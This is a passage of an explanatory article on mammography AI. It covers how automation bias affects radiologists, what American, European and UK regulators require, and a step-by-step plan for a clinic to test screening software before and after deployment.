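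A system with a different design and different training images could give a more independent signal. Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of Transpara, and their results give a rough idea of how much this might help. A warning whenever the versions disagreed would have flagged 35 (22%) of the 159 cancers that the newer version scored below 10, along with an unknown number of healthy women.

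## Do radiologists notice when the system is wrong?

In most screening programmes that use AI, a radiologist also looks at the mammogram and may see a cancer that the software confidently scored as normal. But experiments suggest that many radiologists read mammograms differently when they have the software's assessment. People tend to go along with an automated suggestion even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. This makes an unknown weakness in the system matter much more, because radiologists could miss cancers they would have found without the software.

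### Fourteen unmarked cancers

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then six weeks later read the same 60 with Lunit's software, which marked every region that scored at least 10 out of 100. The researchers had chosen cases on which the software was often wrong. It marked 26 cancers correctly, missed 14, and put false marks on the mammograms of 14 of the 20 healthy women.

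The readers' median sensitivity on the 14 missed cancers was 71% without AI (about ten cancers) and 39% with it (five or six). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a *p*-value of 0.002 for the difference. That is the smallest value the researchers' test can produce with ten readers, so sensitivity presumably fell for all ten.

Unexpectedly, readers recalled fewer of these 14 healthy women with the software than without it, despite its false marks, and median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall one of the women when they read without the software, but only two did after seeing its three marks, which had scores of 35, 35 and 10. Perhaps the low scores reassured them.

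Both results could also have a simpler explanation, because the reading without AI always came first. If the readers had become less inclined to recall anyone by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. A second group that read twice without AI would have shown whether this happened. However, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' eye movements changed only when the software was wrong, which is hard to explain by a general shift toward fewer recalls.

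The size of the drop doesn't apply to a clinic. Nearly a quarter of the cases were cancers that the software had missed, and the mammograms of healthy women that it had falsely marked were so difficult to read that a typical reader working alone would have recalled 11 of the 14 women. The experiment also tested only one product, and the readers had little experience with AI.

### Where radiologists look

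Taib and colleagues recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. On the cancers that the software had missed, the readers made 0.47 fixations per second without AI and 0.44 with it, or about one fewer in a 30-second reading. On the healthy women with false marks, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. (AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers' own abstract gives them for the false marks.)

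These changes look too small to explain four or five extra missed cancers per reader. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Untrained volunteers made a similar mistake in an experiment reported in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023). When a mark was in the wrong place, they were more likely to notice a cancer but call it benign.

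A larger eye-tracking study found a similar change in behaviour but a better outcome. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had 12 Dutch screening radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, with and without AI:

| | Without AI | With AI | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
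| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Share of the breast that the radiologist fixated | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |

The radiologists spent longer on the lesions and looked at less of the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the software marks the right place, but when it doesn't, the cancer is in the part of the breast that now gets less attention. The averages combine both situations and mostly reflect the benefit, because the software was usually right. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the researchers raised automation bias as a concern.

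### Earlier experiments with invented advice

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2004 study in which radiologists using detection software that predated deep learning were more likely to miss cancers that the software had also missed.

The best-known experiment is by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, with help from what they presented as an AI system. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

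| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found similar results with 92 radiologists and another simulated system. The radiologists graded 78% of breasts correctly when the system's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The right and wrong suggestions applied to different breasts, so part of that gap may be because some images were harder to grade. More than half of these radiologists read fewer than ten mammograms a week.

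Both experiments measured whether radiologists chose the right grade, which is a finer judgement than whether to recall a woman. Six of the eight wrong suggestions that Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues wrote were off by one grade.

### Correct marks that radiologists dismissed

Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct mark. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* measured how often this happened. Four radiologists acted as second readers for all 220 women, with the first reader's marks on the screen. A random draw decided whether those marks came from the software or from one of five other radiologists. A separate draw decided whether the second reader knew their source.

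The second readers missed 45 cancers, counting each breast separately. The first reader had also missed 32 of these. The software had marked the other 13, but the second reader rejected the mark. The published sensitivities imply that a little under 30 of the 45 misses happened when the software was the first reader, so the second reader had rejected a correct mark in nearly half of those.

The second readers never dismissed a correct mark made by another radiologist. Distrust of machines can't fully explain why they dismissed 13 correct marks made by the software, because in six of those cases they did not know that the mark came from software. All the marks were plain boxes that looked alike. The researchers suggest that the boxes may have fitted the lesions badly, or that the many false marks may have tired the readers.

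Overall, second readers corrected the first reader's mistakes more often when they knew whether that reader was software or a person (19.1% of cases, against 13.6% when they didn't know). They were also more likely to correct the software's mistakes than a person's, mostly by removing false marks. They caught some kinds of false mark more often than others, removing 63% of those on large, harmless calcifications and 46% of those on small ones, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

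Even so, the final decisions were less accurate with the software as first reader (80.8% correct, compared with 85.0%). At the threshold chosen for the study, the software made many more false marks than the radiologists, and the second readers removed only some of them.

In ordinary screening, the software's false positives far outnumber the cancers it flags, so radiologists have to dismiss most marks. They can easily dismiss a correct mark by mistake along with dozens of false ones.

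### Forty-eight cancers in 117,709 examinations

The trials seem to contradict the experiments. In MASAI, radiologists who saw Transpara's scores and marks found a larger share of the cancers than radiologists doing ordinary double reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* contrasts Taib's results with a study published a week later in the same journal, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists.

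Both can be true, because software rarely misses a cancer that a radiologist would have found. The Norwegian examinations that researchers scored with Transpara 2.1 show how rarely. The radiologists had read them without AI, so the two results are independent:

| | Radiologists found the cancer | Radiologists missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged it (score 10) | 689 | 89 |
| Software did not flag it | 48 | 111 |

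If radiologists trust low scores too much, they can miss only the 48 cancers that they would otherwise have found and the software did not flag. If automation bias made them miss 45% of these, the proportion that a typical reader lost in Taib's experiment, they would miss about 22 cancers. To make up for this, the software would have to help them find 22 of the 89 cancers that it alone had flagged, or one in four. If it helped them find half of the 89, they would find about 23 more cancers than without the software.

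Some of the 89 were probably invisible to any radiologist, and some had a mark in the wrong place, so half may be too high an estimate. But the calculation shows how a trial can find a clear benefit even though some women are worse off than they would have been without the software. Women harmed by an unknown failure mode would be among the 48.

In the cases that Taib and colleagues chose, the software's errors could lower readers' detection rate much further. A typical reader working alone found 71% of the cancers that the software had missed, whereas the Norwegian radiologists found only 30% (48 of 159).

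These cases are also hard to notice because they are rare. In Norway, about one examination in 2,450 had a cancer that only the radiologists found. A radiologist who relied too much on the software would seldom get any sign that they were doing so, and would learn of a missed cancer months or years later, if at all.

Automation bias could be stronger in a clinic than in an experiment because cancer is rarer there. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and only about 0.4% of women screened in North America have cancer. Triage makes cancer rarer still among examinations with low scores. In the Norwegian data, about 0.15% of women who scored 1 to 9 had cancer, compared with 0.8% of all women. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may subconsciously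 change how readily they recall women when triage changes the share of cancers in their reading list.

In an editorial on Taib's study, quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna writes that radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine.

### Do warnings help?

Giving radiologists a general warning that the software makes mistakes appears to do little to reduce their errors. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed some radiologists a video about the pitfalls of medical AI. Others saw a video about its strengths, a video about both, or no video. The groups' error rates did not differ significantly.

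Heat maps made no significant difference in that study either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a more recent experiment with six radiologists, in which heat maps reduced automation bias but did not remove it. Less experienced readers benefited more.

Kunar and Watson tested warnings on volunteers with no medical training. They pasted masses into normal mammograms and drew red boxes to represent the software's marks, which were right for 60% of the masses. In the first experiment, half of the 40 volunteers read that the marks help people find cancers, and the other half read that wrong marks can cause people to miss cancers. Which statement they read made no difference.

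In the second experiment, the researchers warned some volunteers that the marks were often incorrect and told them to ignore the marks. When a mark was wrong, these volunteers missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than volunteers told to use the marks. They still benefited from the correct marks, which suggests that they could not ignore them completely. The evidence for fewer misses was weak (*p* = 0.04). A third experiment, in which cancers appeared in 10% of the images instead of 50%, replicated the reduction in false alarms but not the reduction in misses.

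None of the three experiments included a group that received no message, so the results may show that the encouragement did harm, not that the warning helped. It also makes little sense for a clinic to buy software and then tell its radiologists to ignore it.

More specific information may work better. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) gave people details of how a model performed on particular subgroups of cases. In studies with 225 participants and three kinds of task, these details helped people correct the model's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate than they were.

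No controlled experiment appears to have tested whether telling radiologists about a mammography system's actual weak spots helps them notice when it is wrong. In the double-reading study, all the second readers received a page on the software's performance and common failures, so the study had no comparison group. For such information to help, radiologists would also need to be able to recognise a weak spot, such as dense tissue, before they have found a cancer.

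Showing the marks only after the radiologist has searched the image may be more effective than any warning. Kunar and Watson cite an earlier experiment in which people missed fewer cancers this way than when the marks appeared during the search. With the marks delayed, the radiologist searches the whole breast before the software can draw attention to one part of it.

A list of the software's weak spots could also backfire if radiologists became less careful with mammograms that did not match it. To test this, researchers could give the list to a randomly chosen half of a group of radiologists, then have the whole group read mammograms with cancers the software had missed, some that match the list and some that don't. If radiologists with the list found more of the matching cancers but fewer of the others than radiologists without it, the list would protect women from the known failures but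 harm those whose cancers the software misses for unknown reasons.

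## What should be tested before a system is used, and what do regulators require?

Radiologists correct only some of a system's mistakes, so a clinic has good reason to look for weaknesses before the software affects any patients. Regulators already require manufacturers to do some of this work, mostly by providing evidence of accuracy across all patients and describing known failures. The rules give much less detail on how thoroughly anyone must search for other failures.

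### What American rules ask for

In the United States, the FDA regulates mammography AI as a medical device. Some software that advises doctors is exempt from device rules, but not if it analyses medical images, according to *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, Mondaq's summary of the January 2026 guidance. The FDA (2021) cleared Therapixel's MammoScreen 2.0 as a class II device, the middle of three risk classes. Manufacturers usually have to show that such a device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale, and to meet a list of special controls.

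ODT's *FDA Defines Radiological Computer Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* (2018) sets out the controls for MammoScreen's category. The test images must represent the typical patient population, and readers who are similar to the intended users must do better with the software than without it. The manufacturer must also submit a hazard analysis and a test protocol with pass and fail criteria.

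A related rule, for software that assesses lesions already suspected of being cancer, addresses failures more directly. According to FindLaw's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the label must describe "situations in which the device may fail", such as poor image quality or certain groups of patients, and break down the test results by factors such as lesion type and imaging equipment. A third rule, for software that only marks possible abnormalities, requires manufacturers to disclose the limitations of their algorithms, according to ETO AGORA's *21 CFR § 892.2070 ("Medical image analyzer")*.

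The FDA therefore asks about failure conditions. But the rule on labels includes the qualifier "as applicable" and sets no minimum number of cancers for each type of lesion or machine. A breakdown with only five cancers from one scanner would fit its wording, although FDA reviewers can ask for more.

FDA has separate guidance for updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer can describe planned changes, and how it will test them, in its original application. It can then make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). How well this protects patients depends on the tests in the plan. If a plan required only that overall sensitivity not fall, Transpara's update from version 1.7 to 2.1 would have passed, even though 35 cancers that had received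 the top score no longer did.

FDA's broader guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft marked "not for implementation". It covers the whole life of a product and recommends reporting results for subgroups. An undated FDA agenda puts the final version on the B-list, which the agency works on as its resources allow. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, October 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

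### Europe and the UK

In the European Union, mammography AI needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. An independent certification organisation, called a notified body, checks the manufacturer's evidence. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, analyse known and foreseeable hazards, and warn users in the instructions about the risks that remain. In principle, these requirements cover the conditions in which a system fails. But the regulation also applies to devices as different as sticking plasters and pacemakers, so it doesn't specify which scanners or breast densities to test.

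The EU's AI Act is more specific. It classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a device that a notified body must assess. The instructions for a high-risk system must state its accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed these requirements to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

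In the UK, a product can be legal to sell without being accepted for use in the national screening programme. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, considered the evidence too weak to justify using AI in the programme, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Study*. The committee wanted better evidence on accuracy and on outcomes across the whole screening pathway, both of which concern average results.

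The EDITH trial, which the UK government announced in February 2025, should provide some of that evidence. Nearly 700,000 women are due to take part. At 7 cancers per 1,000 women, that would be about 4,900 cancers, including about 49 in women with a condition that affects 1% of them. Those 49 would be just enough to measure sensitivity in that group to within 10 percentage points, but only if the same software analyzed every woman's images. The trial includes several products, so each would be tested on far fewer of these cancers.

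### The software that came before

In the 1990s, companies developed an earlier kind of mammography software, computer-aided detection (CAD), which marked suspicious areas using features that programmers had designed by hand. *Developing Informatics Frameworks for Evaluating Deep Learning Algorithms for Mammography* (Ramwala, 2025) describes how the FDA cleared CAD in 1998 based on small reader studies, insurers soon began to pay extra for its use, and American clinics adopted it quickly. The paper also reports that over the next two decades, large population studies found no benefit, and radiologists were more accurate when they did not rely on CAD.

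The FDA has since made clearance easier. In January 2020 it moved software that marks possible breast cancers on mammograms into class II, according to Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*.

Today's systems are much more accurate than CAD, and MASAI gives them the kind of evidence that CAD never had. CAD's history still matters for testing because its early reader studies measured how radiologists performed on a small set of selected cases, and those results did not hold in ordinary screening.

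### Listing the failures first

In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) propose that before running the software, auditors list how it could go wrong in its clinical setting, what might cause each error and what would happen to the patient. The auditors then look for these errors by examining the system's mistakes, measuring its accuracy in subgroups and altering the input. In their proposal, users and developers share responsibility for the audit and for monitoring afterwards.

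The approach comes from engineering, where teams often rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of noticing it, and multiply the three ratings. For a mammography system, the start of a list might look like this, with invented ratings:

| Possible failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of noticing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores drop after a machine upgrade, so the system misses more cancers | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
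| The system marks a biopsy clip instead of the cancer | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
| Scores rise after a machine upgrade, so the system flags many healthy women | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| The system gives no result for a woman with implants | 3 | 8 | 1 | 24 |

The products of these ratings are useful for deciding what to test first. Here, a drop in scores ranks well above a rise, although the rise is more likely. The products have no meaning on their own, and another team might choose different ratings.

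The list also helps the manufacturer and the clinic agree on the intended conditions of use, such as the machines, software versions, views and patients. These conditions prevent errors only if something enforces them. Image files usually record the machine's model and software version, so a program can check each examination and send any that fall outside the conditions to two human readers. In Scotland, such a check would have stopped Mia from scoring any examinations until somebody had tested it on the Selenia Dimensions, and would have stopped it again when the machines moved to version 1.8.

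### Four hundred chest X-rays

A clinic can also build its own test set and fill part of it with difficult cases. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues) describes how a Canadian hospital group did this in 2022 for a commercial system that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. The group first defined what the hospital would use the system for, then chose categories of difficult case, worked out how many images each needed, collected them, and compared the system's answers with a radiologist's.

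The set had 410 X-rays. The most recent ones made up 250 of these, and the other 160 were poor-quality images, urgent findings, unusual findings, X-rays with only one abnormality, and collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain. The collapsed-lung X-rays test for the shortcut that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found.

The developer had reported a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 93.4%, but the hospital measured 75.2% and 82.9% on the 250 recent X-rays. Sensitivity was only 50% to 52.5% for urgent, unusual and single findings. Two of those categories had 20 images each, so their true sensitivity could be from about 27% to 73%. A radiologist reviewing the errors found that the system had classified as normal an obvious case of air in the centre of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency. A single miss like this can be enough to change how a hospital uses a product, even when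 the sample is too small to estimate sensitivity precisely.

To decide how many images they needed, Sanayei and colleagues set the lowest sensitivity they would accept. These are some of the numbers from their table, which gives the test an 80% chance of passing a system that performs as expected:

| Expected sensitivity | Lowest acceptable sensitivity | Abnormal cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 68 |
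| 95% | 70% | 19 |
| 85% | 75% | 117 |
| 85% | 70% | 57 |
| 85% | 60% | 24 |

A looser limit needs far fewer cases, which is why the hospital accepted looser limits for its rarer categories.

The hospital could have collected over 80% of the set in six months just by having radiologists save suitable X-rays during their normal work. About half of its chest X-rays were abnormal, so 136 would supply 68 abnormal cases. Breast screening is slower because, at 7 cancers per 1,000 examinations, a clinic would need about 9,700 examinations to find 68 cancers, and these would be typical cancers rather than difficult ones. The researchers also warn that a small set can't replace a large external study, because it can miss modest differences in accuracy. They collected hardly any difficult normal cases because they were mainly worried about missed abnormalities.

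### Eight months in Birmingham

A silent trial can test whether the software works in a particular hospital today, which stored images can't. The system scores each new examination, but nobody uses the result to make decisions about care. The ISRCTN registry lists a British example, *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Study (AIMS) Part C*, in which the software connects to each site's own screening and image systems without affecting patients.

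The breast screening service in South Birmingham ran Mia in this way for eight months, alongside its usual two readers. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, report the results:

| | Readers recalled the woman | Readers did not recall her |
|---|---|---|
| Mia recalled her | 146 women, 58 with cancer | 604 women, 2 found to have cancer |
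| Mia did not recall her | 270 women, 20 with cancer | Not reported |

Mia would have recalled 750 women, compared with 416 for the readers, and it identified 60 of the 80 known cancers, compared with 78 for the readers. The comparison favours the readers, because they had recalled nearly all the women who had further tests, and interval cancers had not yet had time to appear. The abstract omits the number of women screened, so nobody can calculate the recall rates from it.

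The 20 cancers that Mia missed varied in appearance, size and pathology. With so few cases, any pattern would have been hard to see.

The service found the two cancers in the top right of the table by reviewing the 604 women whom apparently only Mia had flagged for recall and calling six of them back. Both cancers were in the part of the breast in question. The trial was then no longer strictly silent, but the two women benefited. A clinic has to decide before a silent trial whether anyone will look at the software's flags. If nobody does, some women may go home with a cancer that a radiologist would have recognised on a second look.

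Another English service, in Derby and Burton, was one of 14 sites using a commercial algorithm. It tried the system as a silent reader and as a third reader, and its radiologists concluded that the system was "not currently of sufficient accuracy" for the national programme, according to Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader*.

### A plan for a clinic with two scanners

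Suppose a clinic wants software to replace one of its two readers. The clinic screens 40,000 women a year, half on scanner A and half on scanner B. Its five-year archive includes 200,000 examinations and about 1,400 cancers.

The clinic chooses four factors to test from its list of possible failures: the scanner, breast density, the main sign of cancer, and whether the woman has had breast surgery or has a biopsy clip. Each factor has two values, which gives 16 combinations. The clinic would need 384 cancers to test 24 per combination. Suppose 40% of its cancers are in dense breasts, 35% appear mainly as calcifications, 20% are in women with a scar or clip, and these features are independent. The archive would then have only about 20 cancers for each of the rarest combinations.

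Software testers often have this problem, and one solution is pairwise coverage. Most known software faults involve one setting or two settings together, so the testers make sure that every pair of values appears somewhere in the test, without trying every combination. Five groups are enough for the clinic's four factors:

| Group | Scanner | Density | Main sign | Scar or clip | Cancers in the archive |
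|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | High | Soft tissue | Yes | 36 |
| 2 | A | Low | Calcifications | No | 118 |
| 3 | B | High | Calcifications | No | 78 |
| 4 | B | Low | Soft tissue | No | 218 |
| 5 | B | Low | Calcifications | Yes | 29 |

Every pair of values from two different columns appears together in at least one row. For example, scanner B and high density appear together in group 3. The reduction in the number of groups to test grows with the number of factors. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, but six groups are enough to cover every pair of values.

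If the software does badly only in group 3, the other groups help to explain why. The combination of scanner B and calcifications can't be the problem on its own, because group 5 has the same pair and the software passed there. Ruling out pairs this way leaves three possible causes: dense breasts on scanner B, dense breasts with calcifications, and dense breasts without a scar or clip. The clinic can then collect more cancer cases to tell these apart.

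The clinic next writes down the pass limits, before anyone sees a result. Otherwise it might be tempted to accept whatever the software achieves. The same principle applies to research, and one screening study in the ISRCTN registry names its subgroups in advance, including density, manufacturer and site, and also commits to analysing the failures. The clinic expects the software to flag about 10% of healthy women and 85% of visible cancers, so it sets these limits:

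| Archive test | Number of examinations | The software passes if it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Recent healthy women | 1,000 per scanner | 80 to 120 of them |
| Typical cancers | 57 per scanner | At least 46, in the right place |
| Each of the five groups | 24 cancers per group | At least 19, in the right place |

The tests use 234 cancers in total. To pass the test on typical cancers, software must flag at least 46 of 57. Software that finds only 70% of typical cancers would pass less than 5% of the time, while software that finds 85% would pass 86% of the time.

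That is reasonable for one test, but a good system with an 86% chance of passing in each of the five groups would pass in all five less than half the time (0.86⁵ ≈ 0.47). The clinic therefore needs a rule for failures. It could retest the system once in any group where it fails, using 24 new cancers, from a neighbouring service if its own archive has too few. A good system would then pass in all five groups 91% of the time, and software that found only 60% of the cancers in a group would pass in that group about 8% of the time.

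After the archive tests, the clinic runs a three-month silent trial on about 10,000 women. Each scanner handles about 385 women a week, so the clinic expects about 38 flags a week on each. It sets an alarm to go off if a scanner's weekly count is below 21 or above 56, which would happen by chance less than once a year. A faulty setting that tripled the flags would set off the alarm in the first week, and one that halved them would set it off in about three weeks out of five. The clinic also counts the examinations that produce no result, and checks that each score reaches the right patient's record.

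Finally, the clinic decides what will trigger new tests once the software is in use:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A new version of the AI | Repeat the archive tests on the new version, and review every cancer that only the old version flagged |
| New software or settings on a scanner | Return to two human readers on that scanner until the AI has silently scored 1,000 women |
| A weekly count outside 21 to 56 | Return to two human readers on that scanner and look for the cause |
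| A new model of scanner, or a new group of women invited | Check the declared conditions and repeat the whole plan |

After a scanner upgrade, collecting mammograms from the 1,000 women takes less than three weeks. The clinic can use these mammograms to adjust the threshold if necessary, but it can learn almost nothing from them about missed cancers. Radiologists find about 120 cancers a year on each scanner, so collecting 57 new ones would take nearly six months. Until then, a cautious clinic would have two people read each mammogram from that scanner.

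### Failures that pass every stage

The plan should catch some failures reliably and others hardly at all:

| Failure | Stage most likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| The software is not meant for women with implants | Declared conditions |
| The threshold is far too low for one scanner | Archive test on healthy women |
| The software is weak on dense breasts with scanner B | Group 3 |
| Files arrive incomplete or go to the wrong record | Silent trial |
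| Scores shift after an upgrade | Weekly counts |
| A new version loses cancers that the old one flagged | Repeat of the archive tests |
| The software is weak only when three factors occur together | None reliably |
| The software is weak on a rare tumour that nobody has listed | None |
| A cancer scores just below the threshold on one exposure and above it on the next | None |
| Radiologists miss cancers because the software gave a low score | None |

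None of the five groups is specific to the combination of dense breasts, scanner B and a scar. About 4% of the clinic's cancers, or 56 in five years, involve this combination. If the software missed 60% of them, it would miss about 34 instead of the expected eight. The 57 typical cancers from scanner B would include only four or five of these, so the software would still pass that test more often than not.

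An unlisted weakness that affects 1% of cancers is even harder to catch. The whole plan would include two or three such cancers, so one or two extra misses would not stand out. Artificial images could provide more examples, but only once someone had thought of the weakness.

The limitation in the last row of the table applies to silent trials in general. They can't measure automation bias, because radiologists can't be misled by a score they don't see. To measure it, the clinic would need a reader study, or a gradual introduction in which a second radiologist rereads a random sample of the examinations that the software scored low.

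### Cost, delay and secrecy

A small clinic may not have the staff or money for all these tests. Most of the cost is radiologists' time. If marking the position of each cancer takes five minutes, marking the 234 cancers would take about 20 hours. Marking all 1,400 would take about 117 hours, but would also let the clinic test the three-way combination that the five groups leave out. Clinics with the same scanners could share the work, and each clinic can reuse its set whenever the software changes. A national programme would do better to run the archive tests centrally, so that clinics don't each pay to repeat them, and leave only the silent trial to each site.

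Testing also delays a tool that probably helps on average. In PRAIM, radiologists using the software found 0.4 to 1.0 more cancers per 1,000 women, depending on whether one accepts the statistical correction. At that rate, a three-month silent trial with 10,000 women would delay the detection of 4 to 10 cancers, as well as any saving in work. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations in which triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening found.

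This objection is serious and a good reason to keep the silent trial short. It is a weaker argument against the archive tests, which the clinic can run while it negotiates the contract and installs the software. The length of testing can also depend on how the software will be used. Software that only adds a check after two human readers can't cause many missed cancers, so it could start early. Software that replaces a reader, or dismisses examinations that nobody else will read, should go through the whole plan first. CAD was also supposed to help on average, and clinics used it for years before anyone knew that it didn't help.

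Manufacturers may be reluctant to let outsiders examine their products, but the tests in this plan use only the scores and marks a product produces, not its network or training data. Ramwala developed ClinValAI, an open-source system that runs commercial software in a secure cloud environment to protect patients' images and developers' intellectual property. He used it to compare several FDA-cleared products on mammograms from seven regional US registries.

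The clinic also needs to keep its test images secret from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer gets them, it can adjust the software until it passes, and the result will no longer show how the software performs on other women. The manufacturer needs to tell the clinic about every update and keep the old version running until the clinic has compared the two. A clinic can insist on both in the contract, and it has the most leverage before it signs.
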